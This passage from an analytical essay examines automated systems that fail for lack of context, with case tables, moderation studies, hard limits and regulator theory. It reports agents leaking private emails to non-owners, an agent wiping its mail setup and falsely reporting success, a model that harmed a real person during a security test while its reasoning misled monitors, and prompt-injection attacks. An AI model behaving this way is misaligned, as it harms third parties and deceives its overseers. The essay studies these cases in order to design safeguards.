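| Removal of the breast cancer post | No | Disputed | Disputed | The post itself |
| Google's flagging of medical photographs | No | No | Yes | The father and the medical staff |
| Google's refusal to restore the father's account despite the police finding | No | Yes | No | Google already had it |
| Year in Review | No | No | Yes | The user |
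| "Keep Calm" T-shirts | No | No | Yes | Anyone who read the slogans |
| Fable's insulting summaries | No | Yes | No | Not applicable |

Supplying the missing fact would have been enough by itself to prevent the failure in eight of the 17 rows, and five more are disputed. These counts don't show how common missing context is in general, because the table lists well-known failures of systems with narrow models, not a random sample. Myanmar has "no" in every column because no single repair would have been enough.

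Several disputed entries, including the one for Waddell & Reed, depend on how one describes the system's purpose. At Moerdijk, even an open outlet might not have saved the reactor. Warsaw is disputed partly because the crew made mistakes, and the pilots may also have lacked a full account of the braking system. After the accident, Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, rewrote the flight manual's description of that system in formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps.

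### Choosing a repair

The two Google rows show why it helps to separate the sources. A message from the clinic could have prevented the flagging. But Google refused to restore the account even after the father sent proof that the police had cleared him, so by then he needed a change of policy rather than more evidence. An engineer who blamed both decisions on a poor classifier would have improved the classifier without correcting either decision.

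The last column helps decide who should make the repair. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a factory where oiling the machines is Lauren's job and not Jane's. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. Jane could also have prevented it, but relying on her might leave her own work undone, and the two would have to coordinate. For similar reasons, it makes more sense for YouTube to check the channel records it already has than to rely on Syrian activists to appeal each removal, particularly when some of them are in prison. Facebook had no comparable record of what a bereaved parent wanted to see, so it had to ask the parent.

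Identifying a cause in this way doesn't settle who is to blame. In another of Hitchcock and Knobe's examples, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a risky drug, a pharmacist properly approves it too, and the patient recovers. People agreed more strongly that the doctor's decision caused the recovery than that the pharmacist's did, even though people don't blame anyone for a recovery. Eric Meyer traced his distress to the designers' failure to plan for users like him, but he defended them against readers who called them callous.

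## Replacing fixed rules with language-model agents

Several of the facts these systems lacked were already in writing. The Instagram image included the words "Breast Cancer", and YouTube stored descriptions of the Syrian channels. Older software could use text only after someone had found a way to reduce it to a number or a category. A language model can take the text itself as input, and companies have begun to use such models in place of thresholds, scripts and human reviewers.

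### One post under two designs

In an invented example, an amateur boxer posts a photo of himself and his next opponent, both wearing gloves, with the caption "I'm going to destroy you on Saturday". Their gym replies with a link to buy tickets.

Under the older design, a classifier puts the probability of a threat at 0.86. The platform removes anything above 0.80, so its software deletes the post and gives the boxer a strike. The written policy may well allow sporting boasts, but the classifier does not take the policy as input. To fix the mistake, staff would have to label many similar posts and retrain the classifier, or raise the threshold and miss some real threats.

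In the newer design, a program gives the model a prompt containing the policy, the post, the photo and the gym's reply. The model generates a verdict, such as "allowed, promotes a sporting event", and ordinary code turns it into an action. Staff can change the policy by editing a paragraph.

The designers no longer have to list every relevant distinction in advance. The platform's staff need not have thought of boxing, because the model learned about it in training. The same is true of other work. A script might restart a server whenever memory use passes 90%, while a model that reads the server's log could find that a backup is running and will soon finish.

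But the model has only what the program puts in the prompt. Without the photo and the reply, the boxer's sentence is nearly as ambiguous for the model as for the classifier. And if the boxer assaulted this man outside the gym last week, the post might be a real threat, but the model would still leave it up because the words and the photo would be the same.

### Do the errors fall?

A general-purpose model doesn't come with a platform's own rules. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) tested a moderation system that sorts content at three levels of detail, with 94 categories at the finest level. Without the rules, the model classified 46.7% of the test examples correctly. When software searched a store of rules and added the most relevant ones to each prompt, accuracy rose to 82.1%. On the 237 examples that belonged in the finest categories, the share the model got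 right at all three levels rose from 7.5% to 76.4%. The model itself stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that missing context had caused many of the errors.

The system's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of violations caught, averaged only 50.2% across all categories, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. The system was probably still handling many rare categories badly. It also wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless examples, slightly more than the 6.4% it flagged without the rules.

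Violations are rare, so if this system checked every post, most posts it flagged would be harmless. The harmless examples in the test may have been unusually difficult, but a system like this seems better suited to examining posts that something else has already flagged.

Language models have had mixed results in content moderation. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which they detected toxic comments better than traditional classifiers, and another in which they struggled with Reddit rules that needed complex reasoning. In the paper's own experiment, models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families and professional reviewers judged whether 1,500 social media videos in a dozen languages contained material that advertisers might want to avoid. The reviewers had higher F1 scores in all three categories tested: drugs and alcohol, death and conflict,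 and children's content. However, the models are now old, and the answers counted as correct also came from professional reviewers, which may have favoured the human side.

Moderation models' scores also depend on the test data. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that existing moderation models averaged an F1 score of 0.92 on hateful statements that another language model had written, but did much worse on some collections of real tweets. A model called SafePhi scored 0.89 on the paper's combined dataset, against 0.77 for OpenAI's moderation model and 0.74 for Llama Guard. Some of SafePhi's lead probably comes from its training on similar examples from the same dataset.

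### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Financial Times, as summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year and cut human review of some kinds of content by more than 90%.

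Meta says that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement alongside employees' complaints to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. According to a daily.dev summary, error rates fell by over 60% in Meta's first tests, but the summary gives that figure next to a result for sexual solicitation, so it may cover different content from the 13% figure.

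Meta and its employees could both be right. An average can improve while results get worse for Burmese speakers or for people who post about war, and the 13% figure doesn't separate errors about context from other errors. The employees' account is anecdotal. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment submitted to the Oversight Board, also lists interpreting context among moderation's persistent problems.

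A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. One employee pointed out that automated systems work faster than people, so mistakes can happen on a larger scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026). If the 13% reduction applies to each decision, the systems would make as many mistakes as people did once they made about 15% more decisions.

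Meta has also put a language model into customer service. Its support assistant on Facebook and Instagram can reset passwords and update profile settings, and Meta promised replies "typically in under five seconds", as quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. For somebody locked out of an account, that is much better than waiting a week, but a fast reply can still be wrong.

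### Facts that somebody has to supply

A language model in place of Knight Capital's router would have had general knowledge of trading, including the principle that a broker shouldn't fill the same order twice. But it would still have kept buying shares unless another part of the system sent it the record that the order was complete.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a similar gap in customer service. Their hypothetical support agent looks up a customer's order history to give personalised advice. The service that holds the history limits how often the agent can request it, so the agent sometimes can't get it and gives generic advice instead. By the repair test this is missing context, and it is hard to catch. Testing when demand is low wouldn't reveal the problem, and a customer who receives fluent generic advice may not realise that the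 agent never had her order history.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent, contextual factors come from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. The groups overlap by design. Ezell and colleagues expect an incident to have a chain of causes, and want investigators to find where different people could intervene. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the code connecting it to the computer doesn't pass on all the error messages. The missing messages are on the same machine, but the model couldn't retrieve them by reasoning better.

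Investigators can recompute a threshold's result from its inputs, but for an agent they need a record of the prompt, the tools the agent used and what those tools returned. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep activity logs and make them available after an incident. Without these logs, investigators could not tell whether the support agent had ignored the order history or never received it.

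An agent also needs to know whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers tried for two weeks to break a group of agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access. The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners unless a request looked openly harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. The agent sent him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails.

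Meta's assistant has a version of this problem whenever somebody asks it to reset a password. The account's owner and a thief might type the same request, so the assistant can tell them apart only with information from outside the conversation, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

### When knowledge goes unused

An agent may fail to act on a fact it has been given. In another experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which she didn't own, and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it offered to reset its whole email account, which it described as a "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, then wiped its email set-up and reported success. The password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall its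 mail software.

Ash lacked one important fact, that a reset on its own computer wouldn't affect the server. But it had already described the step as drastic in its messages, and it asked for confirmation from the person making the request instead of the owner whose email it was about to disable. Shapira and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, a long-standing difficulty in AI of working out everything an action will and won't change.

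A second agent refused to reveal a Social Security number in an email when a researcher asked for it directly. When asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. The agent could evidently recognise that the number was sensitive, but it used this knowledge only when the request mentioned the number.

These cases show that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, the software was at an early stage, and the agents resisted some attacks, such as a request to help forge emails.

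The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has more directly measured the gap between what a model knows and what it does. In July 2026, while the institute was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took harmful action against a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

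The model had described its target as a simulated character, which made the incident look like a case of missing context. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this by restoring the situation just before the harmful step, with simulated tools so that nobody could get hurt. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the target was real and unrelated to the test.

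The researchers tested a repair on a real system, and it failed. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that the action was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it simply continued its task, it took the harmful action as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it did so in every run they observed.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments from models' answers about whether the target was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that it was simulated. If the models had merely been confused, some of their bad arguments would probably have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead a monitor that relies on a model's own explanations.

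Six of the seven models often took harmful action in situations where, when asked, they described that action as harmful. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the target was real. The seventh and newest model, Claude Opus 5.5, never took the harmful action, but its written reasoning more often mentioned that the situation might be a test of its behaviour, which may partly explain the improvement. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

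The report's account of its three causes assumes that a system has one world model and one objective and uses both in everything it does, but a language model may not work like that. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that a language model's safety training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks, though they did not test this. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic World Modeling* that the same system can simulate long chains of consequences at one moment and only react to the next step at another. Either way, an owner can't establish that an agent will use a fact by asking about it, and has to watch what the agent does.

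Directly prohibiting an attack worked much better than giving the model information. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The model's owner might still prefer a system that made attacking impossible.

### Speed, cost, repeatability and manipulation

A language model that takes five seconds to reply is fast enough for customer service, but Knight's router added about $12 million of unwanted positions every five seconds. A model could help choose limits before the market opens or diagnose a fault afterwards, but a faster system would have to stop the orders.

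The cost depends heavily on which model a company uses. *GMP* (2026) tested models on posts that break several rules at once and on rules that change. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-5, scored highest but may be too slow and expensive for real-time moderation. Cheaper models came close enough that a platform could use them for most posts and reserve the expensive ones for difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues recommended a similar division of labour for software that monitors servers.

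A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a language model may not. In the prohibition experiment, a model started 25 times from the same summary and took the harmful action in three of those runs. This variation makes testing harder, because a tester who tries ten runs will usually miss a failure that happens in one run out of 100. It also makes moderation less fair if two boxers post the same boast and only one gets a strike.

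People can manipulate both fixed rules and language models. Sarao placed false orders to mislead trading programs, and users misspell words to get past filters. But Sarao's orders could not change the programs' rules. A language model receives its instructions and the material it judges as text in the same prompt, so someone can hide an instruction in the material, an attack called prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues cite researchers who extracted private information from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent by putting instructions in an email. Similarly, a moderator model that reads a whole post can notice the gym's ticket link, but it might also follow a sentence in the post telling it to approve it.

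### Letting a model interpret and a rule decide

Mixed designs are meant to keep the model's understanding while limiting the harm its mistakes can cause. In the system that Levi and colleagues tested, the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol. Fixed logic then combined the answers, so the model never made the final decision.

For the boxer's post, a platform might ask the model whether the post expresses an intention to hurt someone, whether the target is identifiable, and whether the post promotes a sporting event. The fixed rule would remove a post if the first two answers were yes and the third was no. Staff could then see which answer had caused a mistake, and change the rule without changing the model. But the rule can't correct a wrong answer, and like an ordinary threshold, it doesn't account for relevant facts that the questions leave out. With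 too few questions, the new system would work much like the old one but cost more.

Another mixed design sends doubtful cases to people. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) estimates when a language-model moderator is likely to be wrong, then weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of a human review. If a review costs 50p, a mistake costs £10 and reviewers are always right, a case is worth reviewing when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. If 900 of 1,000 cases have a 1% chance of a mistake and the other 100 have a 30% chance, only those 100 are worth reviewing.

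| Approach | Reviews | Expected mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 39 | £390 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | £500 |
| Review the 100 doubtful cases | 100 | 9 | £140 |

The saving depends on identifying the doubtful cases. If all 1,000 looked alike, each would have the average 3.9% chance of a mistake, and the platform would review none of them. *LLM Performance Predictors* reports better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing uncertainty measures gave. But no such measure is likely to flag a post that lacks the decisive fact and contains nothing odd. If the boxer really has assaulted his opponent, nothing in the post would make the model uncertain, and a reviewer who saw only the post would probably approve it too.

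The design also needs enough reviewers. According to daily.dev, Meta said people would still oversee high-risk decisions such as appeals against closed accounts. But Bot Mutiny reported that one employee described "skeleton teams" that had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employee also described trying to raise problems with moderation teams that no longer existed.

Fixed rules can also limit what a model can do. Suppose a shop lets a model read complaints and propose refunds. Before paying, an ordinary program checks that the order exists, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that the amount is no more than the customer paid. If a complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund £5,000 for a cheaper order, the model may obey it, but the program will block the payment. The program also prevents a second refund when the model has no record of the first.

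For this to work, the program has to take its facts from the shop's records, not from the model. If it relied on the model to report whether the customer had already had a refund, a customer who tricked the model would also get past the program. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had no such separation. They could even edit their own instruction files, so a person who persuaded an agent to edit them could potentially change how it behaved afterwards.

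After the July incident, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise concluded that AISI's own tests must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A language model can make better use of its authority, but the evidence so far doesn't justify removing the fixed checks around it.

Fixed limits on a model's authority work better for some actions than others. A shop can cap refunds at £50 and let the model decide which to grant within that limit. A password reset can't be capped in this way because it gives access to the whole account, so the only fixed rule that can make it safer is one that requires proof of identity.

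## Limiting what a system may do when it knows little

A £50 cap on each refund works without any information about the customer, the complaint or the model that proposed the payment. Suppose a shop with this cap also allows at most 20 refunds an hour, and its staff notice anything odd within three hours. The most it can lose before they step in is 20 × 3 × £50 = £3,000. The limit is the same whether the cause is a bug, a hidden instruction or a missing record, so the shop doesn't have to predict which will occur.

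Caps on the number of actions work well against harm that builds up from many similar actions. Suppose the electricity company's program normally disconnects about 40 homes a day, and a fault in the payment records makes 50,000 customers look overdue. With a cap of 60 a day, nearly all of them will still have power when somebody finds the fault. But the cap would not protect the patient on the ventilator, whose home is one of the usual 40. If a single permitted action can do the damage, the company has to give the program the missing fact or stop letting it take that action.

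### What each kind of limit has to measure

A hard limit is a fixed bound on a system's actions, enforced outside the system's own decision rule. Enforcing such a limit always requires some information of its own, though often very little.

| Limit | What it has to measure | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on size or rate | The system's own actions | One permitted action does the harm |
| Pause after an abnormal outcome | An outcome and its normal range | The harm comes first, or the outcome looks normal |
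| Restriction to tested conditions | Whether present conditions match the tested ones | No sensor or person detects the difference |
| Stopping to ask a person | The system's own uncertainty | The system is confident and wrong, or the person is slow or lacks the fact |

A cap takes the least information to enforce, often just a running total, as with the Market Access Rule, but choosing its level is harder. In the earlier example where harm grew with the square of the scale, the best scale was half the scale at which acting stopped being worthwhile. An owner who has never thought of the rare state can't calculate either scale.

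A pause, such as the five-second one in the Flash Crash, starts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, illustrate this drawback with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the body generate more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin also detect cold air, so the body can respond before the blood cools. A regulator that waits for an error can never remove it completely. That is tolerable in a market that can cancel some bad trades afterwards, but not at Moerdijk, where the first high-pressure alarm came only seconds before the explosion.

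A pause can also start late because the automatic system hides the problem. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warns that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. If a tank has a slow leak, for example, a controller can hold the water level steady by adding water until the pump reaches its limit. An alarm on the pump's workload would therefore sound much earlier than one on the water level.

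Restricting a system to tested conditions works only for differences that somebody can detect, such as the date, the place or the weather. A restriction based on the anti-theft device's own two inputs would have changed nothing on the ferry. But if the rental company had tested the device only at inland branches and then restricted it to those branches, the cars on the islands would have kept running, even if nobody had thought of ferries.

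### When stopping does harm

Doing less is not always safer, although these limits all assume it is. Leveson and Thomas describe several exceptions. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed, but the landing legs gave false signals when they unfolded, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. In 2013, a battery malfunction on an airliner caused the unit that powered the smoke-removal system to shut down, so the valves couldn't direct the smoke away from the cabin.

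People can also make a limit more dangerous if they don't realise it has taken effect. When a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, its weight switches didn't register the landing, so the thrust reversers stayed locked. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

Even a passive safety feature can cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues rank added protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. The equivalent in software is to withhold a permission. An assistant that only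 drafts emails doesn't need permission to reset the mailbox, and if it can't do so, developers don't need to write a rule about when it should.

Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where it isn't, as with an aircraft in flight, something has to keep the process stable instead. The Waymo cars that stalled in intersections fall in between, because one stopped car causes little disruption but many stopping across a city cause a lot.

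### Fewer actions, less control

Limiting a system's actions can also limit its control over outcomes. This follows from Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinguishable possibilities. Suppose one of r disturbances occurs and a regulator responds with one of c actions. Suppose also that, under any one action, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Each action can then turn at most one disturbance into a particular outcome, so at most c disturbances can lead to the same outcome. The r disturbances must therefore lead to at least r/c different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three actions, there are at least three outcomes, and reducing them to one would take nine actions.

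Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a more general form, with each variety V measured as a logarithm:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(actions) − K

In the law of requisite variety, K is the variety that passive buffering removes. Thick walls, for example, buffer a house's temperature. In base-2 logarithms, eight disturbances have a variety of 3 and two actions have a variety of 1, so without buffering the outcomes have a variety of at least 2, or four outcomes. Buffering with K = 1 lowers the minimum to two outcomes. A popular version of the law requires a controller to have at least as much variety as its disturbances. This version omits K and is false in general. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

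Ashby's law of requisite variety is a reason not to limit a system whose job is to counter disturbances. If an autopilot loses half of its possible corrections, passengers will feel more of the gusts. That reason doesn't apply when the system itself is the disturbance, as Knight Capital's order router was to the stock market. Capping the router's orders would have left other traders with less to respond to. MCAS was both kinds of system, because it corrected the aircraft's handling when its sensor worked and became the disturbance when the sensor failed.

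### What the good regulator theorem proves

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper seems to rule out useful limits that contain almost no model of the world. The theorem itself is much weaker. A system is in state S, with fixed probabilities. The regulator chooses a response R according to p(R | S), the probability of each response in each state. The state and the response together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

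H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response by a fixed function of the state, R = h(S).

For the proof, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome a and sometimes outcome b. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. If it picks among several such responses at random, it can use just one of them without changing any outcome, which makes its response a function of the state.

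*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose its response in one of them produces one outcome 5/6 of the time and another 1/6 of the time, an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always choosing the response that gives the more common outcome in that state reduces the entropy to zero.

This falls short of the title in several ways. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". As Richens and colleagues objected, the function h may also be constant, giving the same response to every state. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the theorem assumes perfect information about the state and doesn't require a good outcome. A thermostat that reliably held a room at 350°F would count as a good regulator. So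 would a broken router that rejected every order, since the outcome would always be no trade.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a different result in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within a chosen set of good states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates in response to what it senses. But the observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Neither theorem therefore gives a reason to distrust a position cap, which can keep a firm's holdings below a set figure without a model of why the orders arrive.

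### The broken leg

Of the four limits, only asking a person can bring in a fact nobody planned for. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula. The broken leg is a clear example of missing context because it is rare, the formula doesn't account for it, and it determines whether he will go.

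Grove and Meehl contrast formal prediction, which uses an equation, graph or table, with a person's informal conclusion reached "in the head". In a 1996 preface quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies comparing the two, and the informal method was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. He didn't conclude that people should generally overrule formulas.

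Most of those comparisons set a person's prediction against a formula's. Bail decisions give more direct evidence of what happens when a person can correct the formula. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported in 2023 that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm would have done when they overrode its recommendation. The other 10% did better, and seemed more likely to be using relevant information the algorithm lacked.

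People who overrule a formula can do worse than the formula alone, even if they catch every case where it lacks a decisive fact, because they also see exceptions that aren't there. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and 10 of its 100 mistakes involve a decisive fact that it lacks. A supervisor catches all 10, but also reverses 50 other cases that she thinks are exceptional. If the formula was right in 45 of those, she corrects 15 mistakes and makes 45 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Reversing a yes-or-no prediction improves accuracy only where the formula is more likely to be wrong than right.

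*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* contrasts these results with newer experiments in which people judge very well under natural conditions, using simple rules that suit the problems they usually meet. The results may differ because the comparisons with formulas didn't reproduce such conditions. If so, what the supervisor sees matters. A clerk approving disconnections from a list of names has little chance of noticing a ventilator that an engineer standing in the hallway would probably hear.

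The electricity company could let its staff spare any home without giving a reason, since a wrong decision to wait only delays a payment. Bail judges have no harmless option, because wrongly releasing a person and wrongly detaining one can both hurt someone. They could record the fact behind each override, so that a court could later check which kinds of facts had improved decisions. A fixed list of permitted reasons would prevent many bad overrides, but it would also stop judges from acting on unexpected facts, which are the reason to consult a person.

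### Why supervisors lose the knowledge they need

Bainbridge studied industrial plants where computers did the routine work and people took over when something went wrong. Designers had automated whatever they could, leaving the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. Automation also deprived operators of the practice they needed to do those tasks well. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly in a few steps, but after months of only watching, the same operator may overcorrect and make it oscillate.

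Supervisors also lose knowledge of the current situation. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have that time. Supervisors can't solve this by watching more carefully, because even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Requiring a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

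Bainbridge's remedies include alarms, regular practice on a simulator and a short period of manual control in every shift. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously rather than gradually. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at intervening.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI can erode skill in this way. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain part of the fall.

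*AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay on a software engineer's blog, applies Bainbridge's argument to people who monitor AI agents doing office work. The argument seems right, but language models add another difficulty. Bainbridge held that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. An agent that explains itself in plain English can appear to meet that condition while giving a false account, as Ash did when it reported success with the password email. A supervisor who reads only the agent's account may be as badly informed as one who reads nothing, so she needs a separate record of what the agent did.

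### Choosing between more knowledge and less authority

Invented figures for the electricity company show how the two remedies compare. Its program cuts off 10,000 homes a year and recovers £100 of debt from each. Someone in five of those homes depends on medical equipment, and the company counts the harm of cutting off each of the five as £1 million. It could check a register of medical equipment for £50,000 a year, or send someone to every home first for £200,000. Each check would identify four in five of the homes with medical equipment, independently of the other. The company could instead reduce the supply, leaving enough power for a ventilator but not for an oven. This would recover only £60 per home.

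| Option | Medical homes cut off per year | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect as now | 5 | −£4,000,000 |
| Check the register | 1 | −£50,000 |
| Visit every home | 1 | −£200,000 |
| Do both | 0.2 | £550,000 |
| Reduce the supply | 0 | £600,000 |

Reducing the supply is the best option, even though the company never learns who has a ventilator. If the register listed more than 93% of the medical homes, checking it would be better, because the company could then recover the full debt from everyone else. The choice depends on how complete the information is and what it costs.

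Few owners have figures this precise. They can still work through four questions:

1. What would it cost to supply the missing fact? Boeing already had a second angle-of-attack sensor on the aircraft, so leaving it unused is hard to defend. Facebook could have learned of a death in the family only by prying or asking.
2. Can anyone undo the harm? A platform can restore a hidden post but not deleted data, and delaying the deletion costs it very little.
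3. How fast does the harm build up compared with the time someone needs to notice and respond? Knight's staff watched the positions grow and couldn't stop them in time. A person's approval is no protection at that speed, so an automatic cap has to come first.
4. What does stopping cost, and does the cost rise when many systems stop at once? If it is low, a limit is worth having whatever the other answers are. If it is high, the owner needs better knowledge or a safe way to continue, such as driving to the nearest clear kerb.

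A system's owner can start with a tight limit, collect the cases where it blocked something useful or let through something harmful, and use them to find out which facts the system needs. It makes sense to loosen the limit once the system has those facts, but a long run without accidents under a tight limit is only weak evidence that a looser one would be safe.

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact, the harm is fast and permanent, and stopping is also dangerous. Bainbridge considered failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, where only a reliable automatic response could help. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.
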